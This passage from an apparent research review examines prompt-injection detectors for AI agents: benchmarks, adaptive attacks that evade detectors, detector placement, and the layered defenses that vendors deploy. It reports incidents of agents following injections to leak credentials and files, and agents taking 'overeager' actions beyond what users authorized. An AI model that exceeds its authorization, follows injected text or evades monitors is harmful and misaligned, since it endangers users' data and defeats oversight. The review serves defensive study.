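Most of the large models caught nearly all the attacks but raised too many false alarms to block pages automatically. BrowseSafe-Guard was much better, partly because its training teaches it to compare the two pages in a pair. If f(x⁺) is the logit for the attacked page and f(x⁻) the logit for its control, training adds this penalty to the usual cross-entropy loss:

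0.75 · ln(1 + e^(0.5 − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻)))

The penalty is about 0.64 when the logits are 2 and 1.8, and about 0.02 when they are 2 and −2. Because the two pages share their topic and layout, the detector can reduce the penalty only by responding to the injection.

At a stricter threshold, with a false positive rate of about 1%, BrowseSafe-Guard caught about 97% of attacks in HTML and 83% to 84% in the other two text views. These rates would probably be worse on new websites, because the training and test pages come from the same collection. The injections have dates, so the detector could be tested on attacks that appeared after the training data. That would be more informative, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

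The view also affected which attacks models caught. In Markdown, detection fell by 14 to 16 points for three types of attack, including attempts to give the agent a new role, but by only 4 points for explicit overrides. Of the attacks that GPT-OSS 20B detected, it flagged 18.5% in only one text view. Counting an attack as detected if the model flagged it in any of the three text views raised its TPR from 73.7% in the best single view to 87.7%. Combining views also adds false positives, so the model's combined FPR would be at least 35%, its rate in the worst single view.

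These differences come from the detectors, because the benchmark includes only pairs in which the injection appears in all four views. It therefore can't measure how often a real attack is present in the source but missing from the screenshot.

Given only screenshots, a second version of BrowseSafe-Guard caught about 93% of attacks with a false positive rate of 6.1%. GPT-5.4 nano caught 95% of attacks in HTML but only 25% in screenshots. Its false positive rate also fell, from 48% to 7%, so part of the drop in detection came from the model flagging fewer inputs of any kind.

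### Attacks revised after a failure

The benchmark's adaptive part, BrowseSafe-Adapt, gave an automated attacker up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks. The attacker could use the agent's responses to revise the injection's wording, formatting or location. The original injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks, depending on the agent. Revised versions succeeded on 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% against the other five agents.

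The detector BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 94.5% of the original attack pages when placed in front of an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but it was much less effective against later versions. The attacker succeeded within eight attempts 60% of the time with the detector and 79% without it. Within 64 attempts, the rates were 84% and 94%. The detector also reduced the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 98% to 91%.

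### Attacks in other languages

Of the 11 attack types in the original BrowseSafe test, attacks using languages other than English had the lowest balanced accuracy averaged across models, at 76.0%, compared with 85.0% for attempts to extract the system prompt. Zhang and colleagues conclude that detectors rely heavily on features of English. That is plausible, but the attacks also differed in other ways, and balanced accuracy doesn't separate missed attacks from false alarms.

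A detector can fail on an unfamiliar language in two opposite ways. It may miss attacks written in that language, or it may flag ordinary messages just because they are in that language. The second kind of detector would have an excellent true positive rate on translated attacks but would be useless to people who write in that language.

Meta's two Prompt Guard 2 models provide some evidence that multilingual encoders help detect attacks in other languages. The larger, multilingual model lost much less AUROC outside English than the smaller, English-only one, though the difference in size may explain part of the gap. A multilingual encoder isn't enough by itself. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) compared prompts in four languages with a fixed list of English jailbreaks and found that detection at low false-positive rates depended critically on which multilingual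 embedding model was used.

*BrowseSafe++* covers dozens of languages, but unevenly. About 89% of its injections include English, and in 24% of pairs the injection shares no language with the page, usually because the injection is in English and the page is not. A detector could learn to flag the change of language, which would cause false alarms on harmless bilingual pages. The paper doesn't report TPR or FPR by language.

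### Remedies for disguised text

Before screening text, a developer can normalize it by replacing look-alike characters and removing invisible ones. As with removing markup, the protected model has to receive the same cleaned copy. Cleaning can damage legitimate text, because accents distinguish words in many languages, and Persian and several Indian scripts use invisible characters to control how letters join.

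Translating everything into English is a more ambitious kind of normalization. *Sentra-Guard* (2025) reports that a detector with a translation step caught more than 96% of attacks in every combination of language and model, with an FPR below 2.1%. This is weak evidence for translation because the paper's figures are inconsistent. It also gives a rate of 94.3% for one combination in Arabic, and its overall results list eight errors among 24,145 prompts but count 24,144 as correct.

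Another option is to give the detector the protected model's tokenizer, so both split text the same way. Probes on the protected model's activations do this automatically. Using the same tokenizer should help with fragmented words, but a small detector still can't interpret a language or cipher it never learned. There is little direct evidence on how much matching tokenizers helps.

Training a detector on altered text can teach it to recognize disguised attacks, provided that some benign examples are altered in the same way. Wolf Defender was trained this way, but its overall F1 score doesn't show how much this helped.

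Screening a page in more than one format, such as its screenshot and its source text, can catch instructions that a detector misses in one of them. The format the agent reads should take priority, since a detector that sees only the screenshot can't protect an agent that reads hidden source text. Each added format raises cost and produces more false alarms, so a company should measure the combined false positive rate before blocking pages on a single alarm.

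### Testing low-resource languages

*MIPIAD* (2026), which presents a detector for English and Bangla, illustrates how hard it is to test detectors in a language with little available data. Its Bangla attacks were machine-translated from English templates, and the paper acknowledges that translation may weaken the instructions or add odd wording that makes the attacks easier to detect. The training and test data came from the same templates, with about ten attacks for every benign text.

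A better test would use attacks written by fluent speakers, alongside ordinary emails and web pages in the same language. Researchers would confirm that each attack works on the protected model and compare it with an English attack that has the same goal. They would run the detector first with its English threshold, then with one set for the other language, to see whether adjusting the threshold fixes the problem. To isolate the encoder's effect, they could train a multilingual and an English-only encoder of the same size on the same examples.

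Such a test needs about 300 benign texts with no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that the FPR is below 1%. With 300 attacks, a measured TPR of 80% would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The *BrowseSafe++* test set has enough benign pages in Russian, Spanish, Portuguese and Chinese, but it reaches 300 injections only in Spanish. It has four injections in Hindi and none in Bangla.

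## Do detectors hold against attackers who adapt?

When researchers have tested detectors against attackers who could see how the detector responded to each attempt, the attackers have beaten most of the detectors. There is less evidence on how much effort this takes, and even less on how many real attackers make that effort.

### Why a fixed test gives an upper bound

Suppose a detector catches 99% of injections with one wording, 90% with a second and 30% with a third. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its true-positive rate (TPR) is 73%. An attacker who discovers which wording gets through will use only the third, and the TPR falls to 30%. For any set of attack strategies *a*:

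min over *a* of TPR(*a*) ≤ mean over *a* of TPR(*a*)

The attacker can also invent strategies that aren't in the test set, so the real minimum may be even lower. A fixed test therefore gives an upper bound, apart from sampling error, on how often the detector will catch a well-informed attacker. This assumes the third wording also works on the protected model, since an attack that the model ignores is useless.

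An adaptive test gives a tighter upper bound on a detector's robustness than a non-adaptive test does. It is still only an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed where the tested one failed.

### What the attacker can learn

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker access. The table applies them to detectors and adds a fourth, for an attacker who gets no response at all.

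| Level | What the attacker learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | The detector's weights, and so the effect of any change to a text | A downloaded classifier such as Prompt Guard |
| Scores only | A number for each text they submit | A hosted service that returns a score, such as Cloudflare's |
| Final decision only | Whether the detector flagged each text | A service that answers true or false, such as Prompt Shields |
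| None | Nothing | Text on a web page, waiting for an unknown agent |

An attacker who has read a paper about a defense may know exactly how it works without being able to query it.

### The central evaluation

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., October 2025) is the broadest adaptive test of injection detectors described here. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve defenses against jailbreaks and injections. Most had attack success rates (ASRs) near zero in their original evaluations. Six of the twelve detect injections: Protect AI's classifier, Meta's Prompt Guard, PIGuard, Google's Model Armor, DataSentinel and MELON.

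The main attack on all of these except DataSentinel was an automated search on 80 AgentDojo cases. A language model wrote candidate injections, received feedback on how well they worked, and revised the promising ones, for up to 800 attempts per case. The table gives results for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, plus the search's ASR against GPT-5 Mini. "Fixed ASR" is for AgentDojo's standard attack, and the last column is the median number of attempts before the first success.

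| Detector | User tasks completed | Fixed ASR | Search ASR | Search ASR, GPT-5 Mini | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% | 13 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% | 46 |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% | 22 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% | 20 |

PIGuard and MELON show the effect of adaptation most clearly. Both stopped every fixed attack on the Gemini agent, but under the search PIGuard let through 71% of cases and MELON 89%. Prompt Guard and Model Armor barely reduced the success rate of even the fixed attacks, so adaptation explains only part of their poor results. Protect AI's classifier seems to have made GPT-5 Mini easier to attack, but that row leaves out cases where the attacker could not succeed because the detector had removed the secret they were supposed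 to steal.

MELON's developers assumed that the attacker wouldn't know the neutral prompt used in its second run. Against an agent running on Llama 3.3 70B, the search reached an attack success rate of 76% even though it wasn't designed to attack MELON, apparently because some texts worked only in the real run. When the attacking model was given MELON's design, the rate rose to 95%.

Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to attack DataSentinel. They rewarded it for getting the protected model to do the wrong task and for getting the detection model to repeat its secret key, which exploits the gap that Choudhary and colleagues had identified. The attacking model did badly at first, then found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them. It bypassed the detector in every case, and the protected model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about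 as well as with no defense. The test covered only two tasks, sentiment analysis and spam detection.

#### People against the search

More than 500 people also entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They didn't know which defense they faced, if any, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. At least one contestant succeeded on each of the 29 combinations of case, model and defense that both the contestants and the search attempted. The search succeeded on 69% of them, and the best contestant to attempt all 29 succeeded on 75%. The comparison somewhat favors people because the search ran only once on each combination, while hundreds of contestants could try.

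The share of submissions that succeed in such a contest is a poor measure of a detector's strength. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without Prompt Guard and 23.8% succeeded with it. Prompt Guard only blocks text, so it can't have helped the attackers. The rate was probably higher because people reused attacks that had worked elsewhere, or because the more skilled contestants spent longer on the defended version.

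#### Why the attacks got through

Nasr and colleagues think detectors could catch the successful attacks, many of which look like ordinary instructions, only by raising more false alarms. The task completion rates in the table support this. PIGuard resisted the attacks best of the six, but the agent using it completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent. More false alarms didn't reliably improve security, however. Protect AI's classifier reduced task completion just as much and still let attacks through in 90% of cases.

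#### How far the results carry

The search had access to each detector's score and verdict. This is less of a concern for the three open classifiers, which anyone can download and query, than for Model Armor.

Nasr and colleagues also assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defense could fail rather than how much effort breaking it would take. The search rarely needed its full budget, taking a median of 13 attempts with no detector and 20 to 46 with one. If attempts were independent, a detector that misses 5% of attacks would multiply the number needed by 20, but the detectors multiplied it by less than four. The medians leave out cases where the search never succeeded, so they understate how many more attempts the detectors made necessary, especially for PIGuard, which the search never got past in 29% of cases.

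The rows don't rank the detectors fairly, because each detector had a different false-positive rate (FPR). Nasr and colleagues found small signs of robustness but doubt these would remain if the detectors were tuned to an acceptable FPR.

### An attacker with full access

In an earlier study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defenses on 100 cases from InjecAgent, using agents built on two small models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B. The attacker knew the weights of both the agent and the detector and used them to optimize a short string that accompanied the injection.

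Three of the eight defenses were detectors. Once attackers adapted, the share of attacks that Protect AI's classifier caught fell from 61% to 1% with the Vicuna agent and to 10% with the Llama agent. When Vicuna itself judged the texts, its detection rate fell from 34% to zero. The third detector, a perplexity filter, was designed to catch optimized strings, which are often gibberish. It caught 65% of strings optimized without regard to the filter, but only 1% of those optimized to read more naturally.

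The adaptive attack succeeded more than half the time against every defense. The undefended Llama agent followed only 9% of the original injections, so the optimized string both hid the injection and made the agent more likely to follow it.

Attack strings usually worked best against the defense they were optimized against, so a test that reuses attacks built for another defense will overstate a detector's robustness. But Zhan and colleagues tested each defense alone and didn't measure false alarms. Both agents ran on small models, and the method needs a model whose weights are available. In later tests by their own developers, PIShield and BASIS did better against attackers with full access, but those results are less conclusive.

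### The LLMail-Inject contest

A contest that Microsoft researchers helped organize put participants closer to the position of a real attacker. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes how 839 people tried to hijack a simulated email assistant. To win, they had to write an email that reached the assistant, got past the defense, and made the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. At the hardest level, the message had to include a figure from someone else's email.

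Contestants knew in general terms how each defense worked. After every entry, they learned whether the detector had flagged it and which parts of the goal the entry had achieved, but they never saw the assistant's reply or a detector score. That puts them at the third level in the table of attacker knowledge, with unlimited free attempts.

The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew 370,724 entries. About 3,000 of them (less than 1%) succeeded completely. Another 21,400 would have succeeded if a detector hadn't flagged them, so the detectors stopped roughly seven in eight of the attacks that worked on the assistant. Detection worked much better here than it did for Nasr and colleagues, even though these attackers were adapting too.

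The results varied a good deal between detectors. In the next table, the share of teams that got through is for the hardest level with GPT-4o mini as the assistant's model. The number of entries before a team's first success is an average over all levels and both assistant models. The organizers replayed the 25,323 first-phase emails that had made the assistant send a message, and the third column shows how many each detector caught. The last column is the FPR on 1,000 real office emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company whose mail became public.

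| Defense | Teams that got through | Entries before first success | Attacks caught on replay | FPR, Enron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | 60% | 89 | 60.4% | 0.0% |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76.1% | 4.0% |
| Language model judge | 32% | 506 | 99.4% | 5.0% |
| All together | 17% | – | 99.8% | 10.0% |

The judge caught 99.4% of the attacks on replay, yet almost a third of the teams that tried beat it at the hardest level. Most of the replayed emails had been written to beat other defenses, and a team needed only one that worked. The teams that succeeded made an average of 506 entries first, though the number varied enormously from team to team. That is a lot of work for a person typing emails by hand, but an automated search may be able to make that many attempts in an afternoon.

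The judge was more secure, but it also raised more false alarms. It flagged one Enron email in twenty, while Prompt Shields flagged none. The replay used stricter thresholds for Prompt Shields and TaskTracker than the contest did, so the settings behind the last two columns aren't exactly the same.

Evading a detector seems to make an attack weaker. Among entries that a detector flagged, 19% made the assistant call its email tool, compared with 4% of unflagged entries. Part of that gap may come from contestants who sent harmless emails to test the detector. The rest is consistent with the suggestion by PIShield's developers that evading the detector conflicts with getting the assistant to act. An email vague enough to pass for office correspondence may also be too vague to make the assistant do anything.

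#### The second phase

In March and April 2025, the organizers ran the contest again with stronger defenses. They updated Prompt Shields, rewrote the judge's prompt, moved TaskTracker to newer models and blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks. None of the 90,916 entries got past the combined defenses when the assistant ran on GPT-4o mini.

That is the best result for layered detection in any of these tests, but it is hard to say what caused it because the organizers changed everything at once and only 218 new people joined. The attacks did get harder for Prompt Shields to detect. Its original version caught 60% of the working attacks in the first phase and 43% in the second. With the first phase's settings, the full combination also flagged 10% of the Enron emails, which Abdelnabi and colleagues consider too many for a real product.

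### Newer tests

Tests from 2026 also mostly suggest that detectors don't hold against attackers who adapt, but these tests are small or concern other kinds of defense. BrowseSafe-Guard slowed but did not stop an automated attacker that had 64 attempts. Munirathinam adapted attacks to a detector that looks for text resembling known attacks, and the detector went from catching 19 of 20 to catching none. A second detector, which looks for changes in writing style, went from catching all attacks to catching none. However, a combination of several detectors caught all 20 attacks adapted to the second detector.

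This last result is weaker than it sounds, because the attacker had adapted to one detector and not to the combination. The detectors fail on different texts, which is useful against an attacker who doesn't know what else is running, but the test provides little evidence about attackers who do know. It also used only 20 inputs at a time, and the developer was evaluating their own software.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that revised its attacks over hundreds of rounds, trying to extract secrets from nine defended set-ups. Every defense that relied on the target model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defense that held was ordinary code that checked each reply before the user received it, which had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This supports the skeptics' preference for fixed rules, but searching replies for a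 known secret is a narrow problem. A program can't search an email for every possible unwanted instruction.

Many evaluations still don't include an adaptive attacker. *PIDS-Bench*, published in September 2026, uses attackers who get no feedback and never change their texts, and it describes adaptive attackers as a separate setting outside its scope.

### How many real attackers adapt?

If most real attackers copy old injections and never check whether they work, a detector that fails against a persistent expert could still stop most attacks. *BrowseSafe++* offers some evidence, since most of its injections come from production websites. Around 96% of the injections in the benchmark carry the label "explicit", meaning that they openly state a command. About 3% are indirect and 1% are written for stealth. (These shares include the synthetic injections from the original BrowseSafe, which make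 up a sixth of the collection.)

The injections also rarely worked when the researchers replayed them unchanged, so whoever wrote them had probably not refined them against current models.

However, the collection overrepresents crude attacks, because any attack adapted well enough to get past the filters that selected the pages would be missing. Only about 2% of the pairs from production websites are emails, although a targeted attack on one company would more likely arrive by email than on a public page.

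OpenAI, by contrast, reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. Both could be true, since there may be many crude injections that rarely work and a few careful ones that often do. In that case, a company could not learn much about its expected losses by counting injections.

How much adaptation helps also depends on the attacker's goal. With up to 64 attempts and no detector, the automated attacker in *BrowseSafe++* succeeded in 81% of tasks where the goal was to change GPT-5.5's answer, and in 29% where the goal was to change something in the application, such as a file or a message. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 41% and 8%.

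Companies that run detectors could measure adaptation more directly by looking for series of similar texts from one source whose detector scores fall over time. Such a series would be a strong sign that someone was testing the detector. The method would miss attackers who practice on their own computers, so it would give a lower limit on how much adaptation occurs.

### What would settle the dispute

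Skeptics and defenders of detection could agree on most of these results and still disagree about how much harder a detector makes an attack. A test could settle this by measuring the effort an attack takes without the detector and with it set to a false positive rate that a company would accept.

Such a test would first set every detector's threshold to the same FPR, perhaps 1%, on benign text from the application. The same attacker would then try the same goals against the same agent, once with the detector and once without. The main result would be a ratio:

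cost multiplier = attempts needed with the detector / attempts needed without it

The medians from Nasr and colleagues give PIGuard a multiplier of about 3.5 (46 / 13) on the Gemini agent. That figure ignores failed searches, which a proper calculation would count as using at least their full budget. PIGuard also raises more false alarms than most companies would tolerate. LLMail-Inject recorded attempts and kept false alarms fairly low, but every level had some defense, so there is no undefended baseline for calculating a multiplier.

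The test would have to be repeated at each level of attacker knowledge. For planted web pages and emails, the most important case is an attacker who practices on a copy of the detector or a similar one, then gets one attempt at the real system and sees no response. Secrecy and variety among detectors help a good deal if attacks that beat the practice detector usually fail against the real one. If those attacks usually carry over, a low multiplier in the laboratory means little protection in deployment.

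*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a similar protocol for defenses that restrict an agent's actions. The attacker knows the defense's policy, and the protocol measures how many fewer tasks the agent completes and how often the user has to approve something. Testing detectors and restrictions under one protocol would show which gives a company more security per lost task.

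The answer would also need updating as attackers' tools improve. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that models resisted injections less well when the attacker used a more capable model, although they tested the models without any outside detector.

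## What does a detector add in a deployed system?

A detector's benefit depends on the agent it protects, the attacker, and what the system does after an alarm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports tests where adding a detector cut the attack success rate (ASR) by 80% for one coding agent and 7% for another.

### Seven places for a detector

Suppose an office manager asks an AI agent to pay the caterer's latest invoice. The agent looks up the company's payment rules on a shared drive, reads the descriptions of its email and payment tools, and opens the email with the invoice. It then saves the caterer's bank details for next time, proposes a transfer and reports back. A developer could put a detector at any of these points.

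| Place | What the detector reads | What it misses | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | The request | Anything planted in later text | The user has to rephrase |
| Retrieved document | The payment rules | Changes made after the scan | The agent works without a rule it needed |
| Tool description | The text that explains a tool to the model | What the tool later returns | No task can use the tool |
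| Tool output | The email, before the agent reads it | A lie that looks like normal business | The agent can't find the invoice |
| Memory write | The note the agent wants to save | A false but ordinary fact, such as a wrong account number | The user has to repeat a detail |
| Proposed action | The recipient and the amount | Harm done through the reply | A retry or a request for approval |
| Final answer | The report to the user | Actions the agent has already taken | The user may think the payment failed and repeat it |

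A check on the user's message does little against indirect injection, and it can fail against direct injection too. In a February 2026 security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work but also asked it to send login credentials to an outside address. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Because the user had typed the request, it didn't conflict with the user's task. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's file and network access would have worked.

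Tool descriptions are hard to screen because they normally consist of instructions to the model. A developer can inspect a locally installed tool and keep the same version, but the owner of a remote tool can change its description after the user has approved the tool, so one check at installation isn't enough.

A single miss does more harm when an agent has memory, because an injection saved in its notes or project files is loaded again at the start of every session. Anthropic expects classifiers will have to scan this material at startup. That would catch text that reached the files without being scanned. If the classifier has already missed an injection, rescanning helps only if someone has updated the classifier or the scan includes new context.

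Text can also gain trust as it moves between agents. When one agent delegates work to a helper, the helper may treat the instructions as a user's request, and the first agent may trust the helper's report more than it would trust a web page. Claude Code checks a task when an agent delegates it and reviews the helper's actions when the results come back.

### After an alarm

AgentDojo's 2024 baseline detector aborted the run when it flagged an injection. This stopped most of the attacks that had worked without it, but more than halved the agent's task completion under attack.

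Dropping only the flagged text lets the agent continue, but it removes the invoice along with the injection. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code instead leaves the text in place and adds a warning that tells the agent to treat it as suspect and return to the user's request. A false alarm then does very little harm, but the agent still reads the injection and may follow it despite the warning.

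Asking the user makes sense when the user has information the detector lacks, such as whether the caterer really changed banks. But people stop reading requests that come too often. Claude Code's action classifier therefore returns its refusals to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task. The user gets a question only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If Claude Code is running without a user, the process ends at that point instead.

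Another response is to let the agent keep reading but take away the tools that could do harm. After an alarm about the email, the assistant could still summarize the invoice, but the user would have to make the payment. This applies David C's rule on limiting a model's privileges, but it doesn't protect the summary.

Logging alone doesn't prevent attacks, but it is a good way to measure false alarms before turning on blocking. Anthropic warns that once an injection has led an agent to send data out, the log of the agent's actions contains only a successful, authorized call. An investigator would need a record of the text the agent read and the detector's score for it.

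### Cutting out the injected part

If the system could remove the injection and keep the rest of the email, a correct alarm wouldn't cost the user the task. PromptArmor asks a language model to copy out the injected words and then deletes them. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptLocate*, developed a method that doesn't depend on a model quoting the text correctly. It has three steps:

1. Split the text into segments. PromptLocate compares the embeddings of neighboring words and starts a new segment wherever their similarity falls below a threshold.
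2. Find the injected instructions. A version of DataSentinel, adapted to recognize partial instructions, looks for the earliest segment at which all the text so far triggers an alarm. PromptLocate marks that segment, sets it aside and repeats the search until the remaining text passes.
3. Find the injected data. An attacker's instruction may come with material to work on, which contains no instruction for a detector to find. PromptLocate examines the segments after each injected instruction and marks those that make the rest of the text less probable according to a language model.

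Suppose the caterer's email contains a menu, a request for a limerick, a few lines about octopuses for the limerick to use, and a question about the number of guests. Step 2 should mark the request. Step 3 should mark the lines about octopuses, because a question about guests is less likely to follow those lines than to follow the menu.

Step 1 may cut an instruction in half, and a detector that checks each segment separately may flag neither half. Checking growing stretches of text helps because the detector can then flag the two halves together.

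Jia and colleagues tested the method on eleven datasets against eight existing attacks and eight designed to defeat particular steps of the method. They report that it located the injections accurately even when the detector missed some segments. The method assumes that the attacker controls only part of the text, because an email written entirely by the attacker has no clean version to recover. It can also cut too little, which leaves part of the injection for the agent to read, or too much, which may delete legitimate text such as the amount due.

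Knowing where the injection was helps an investigator even if the agent never uses the cleaned text. On a page of product reviews, for example, the location can reveal which reviewer planted the injection.

### Delay and outages

Anthropic advises developers to send each tool's raw output to a small model and pass it to the agent only if that model detects no injection. The agent therefore has to wait for the detector every time a tool returns output. In a task with 20 tool outputs, a classifier that takes 12 milliseconds per output adds about a quarter of a second, while a judge that takes 1.5 seconds per output adds half a minute.

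If the detector runs in parallel, the agent starts working on the text at once and waits for the verdict only before acting:

added delay = max(0, detector's time − agent's time)

WebAgentGuard works this way and usually finishes before the agent does. The agent has to wait for the verdict before taking any action, including opening a web page, because the address can leak data. If the detector flags the text, the system also has to discard whatever the agent wrote after reading it, or the injection could remain in the agent's notes.

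A hosted detector that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes a month. During that time, the application can either pass text through unscreened (failing open) or refuse to process it (failing closed). Anthropic's advice to developers amounts to failing closed, since the application can process text only if a report from the detector permits it.

Failing open is dangerous if an attacker can cause the failure, for example with a document so long that the detector times out or skips it. Failing closed lets the same attacker stop the agent. In the caterer's invoice example, a sensible compromise would let the agent read and summarize during an outage but not send mail or money. The application also has to distinguish "no injection found" from "not scanned". Some commercial services report these two results in ways that are easy to confuse.

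### Anthropic's two layers

Anthropic has published detailed figures for its own agents, but the best-known figures measure different layers of defense. In Claude Code, a detector scans files, web pages, command output and other tool results before they reach the agent. Anthropic calls this detector a probe but doesn't say whether it reads activations, as the probes in earlier sections do. A separate classifier checks the agent's actions before they run, except for edits inside the project folder and actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file.

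The action classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described it, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive tool outputs or the agent's explanations, so neither injected text in those outputs nor a hijacked agent's justifications can influence it directly. When Anthropic added that material, the classifier got worse at catching agents that exceeded their instructions. When Anthropic also removed the user's messages, the classifier missed less but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

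A classifier that doesn't see tool outputs can confirm that the user asked for a payment, but it can't check whether the account number came from the real invoice.

The classifier first gives a yes or no without reasoning, and only flagged actions get a slower check with reasoning. The table shows Anthropic's results.

| | Benign actions blocked (10,000 real) | Overeager actions missed (52 real) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic) |
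|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also clears some dangerous actions that the fast check had caught.

The 17% is the miss rate for "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorized while trying to help. No attacker was involved, so the figure doesn't measure how often the classifier misses injections. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. With only 52 cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The 5.7% comes from attempts that are closer to what an injection might cause, but Anthropic generated them rather than collecting them from hijacked agents.

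Anthropic also reports an ASR against Claude Opus 4.7 of about 0.1% on single attempts and 5% to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts, on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic cites these figures as evidence for its whole model layer, which includes training, system prompts and classifiers, so they don't measure the separate effect of the detector on tool outputs. Anthropic has since retired the benchmark because Claude models had been scoring at or near the maximum for several releases.

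Anthropic argues that an injection has to get past the detector and then cause an action that the action classifier rates as safe and in line with the user's request, which is harder than doing either alone. This is plausible because the action classifier never reads the text that got past the detector. But a single attack can be designed to get past both. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, August 2026) reports Johann Rehberger's claim of an attack that works 80% of the time. In a few cases, the classifier blocked the agent's attempt to stop the harmful code.

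Behind both layers, Anthropic limits the agent's access to files and the network. These limits have failed too. In one case, a malicious file in a user's folder led Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, to upload other files to an attacker's account. The upload went through Anthropic's service, which the network rules had to allow. Anthropic now accepts such requests only if they carry the session's own credentials, a fix that doesn't depend on recognizing the malicious file.

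### Microsoft and Google

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists several layers of defense at Microsoft. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions, the Prompt Shields classifier screens for injections, and FIDES enforces fixed rules by tracking how information flows through an agent. Microsoft has reason not to rely on the classifier alone, since the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot got past a deployed classifier in 2025.

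PYMNTS reports only that Google has systems that detect and respond to threats in real time, a description too general to show where they fit in the sequence above. Google's Model Armor could check the agent's input or its final answer.

Few developers publish figures that would allow a comparison. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 covers injection only for attacks on connectors to outside services, and it uses attacks that OpenAI already knew about.

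### The same agent with and without a detector

The most direct way to measure a detector's benefit is to attack the same model with the detector off and then on. Anthropic reports such a comparison for coding agents. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each one. The last column counts the scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded despite the detector. "Thinking" means the model reasons before it answers.

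| Agent's model | ASR, no detector | ASR, detector | Reduction | Scenarios still broken (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, thinking | 90.9% | 18.2% | 80% | 40 |
| Fable 5, thinking | 86.9% | 34.1% | 61% | 39 |
| Fable 5.1, thinking | 56.9% | 12.8% | 77% | 36 |
| Sonnet 5, no thinking | 40.3% | 37.5% | 7% | 40 |
| Sonnet 5, thinking | 19.5% | 15.8% | 19% | 35 |

With the detector, an attacker needs about five times as many attempts on average to succeed against Opus 5, but an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeds in every scenario. The detector adds much less protection for Sonnet 5. The system card doesn't explain the difference, but the attacks that work on Sonnet 5 may be less blatant, which would also make them harder for a detector to catch.

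These conditions are deliberately harsh. Anthropic points out that a real attacker usually can't practice on the exact task and risks discovery with every attempt. The card doesn't include the detector's false-positive rate or its effect on ordinary tasks, so these results show only the detector's benefit.

The result for Fable 5.1 also shows that safeguards can interfere with each other. Anthropic runs a separate classifier for dangerous cybersecurity requests, and when it flags a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened to about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests in the test. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, which was easier to hijack. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijack.

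The benefit also varies with what the agent reads. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic found that the detector lowered the ASR from 7.0% to 2.1% in coding, but only from 7.1% to 5.1% when the agent operated a computer through its screen. VentureBeat reports a similarly limited benefit on screens for the earlier Opus 4.6, where safeguards lowered the chance of at least one successful attack in 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. The detector made no difference on screens for the more robust Opus 5 with thinking (0.18%) or Fable 5.1 (0.07%), though their ASRs were already so low that there was little left to prevent.

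The best results were for browser agents. With both the detector and the action classifier running, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 or Opus 5 in 110 scenarios, compared with 2.6% and 2.1% of attempts without these safeguards. But the attacks came from earlier tests against Opus 4.7, so the attacker hadn't adapted to the safeguards. Zero out of 110 is also consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.7% of scenarios. And since both safeguards were on, the test doesn't show which of them stopped the attacks.

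Improving a detector can matter as much as having one. In an earlier browser test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with its old safeguards and 1.4% with new ones. Of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, the old safeguards stopped about one in 20 and the new ones about five in six.

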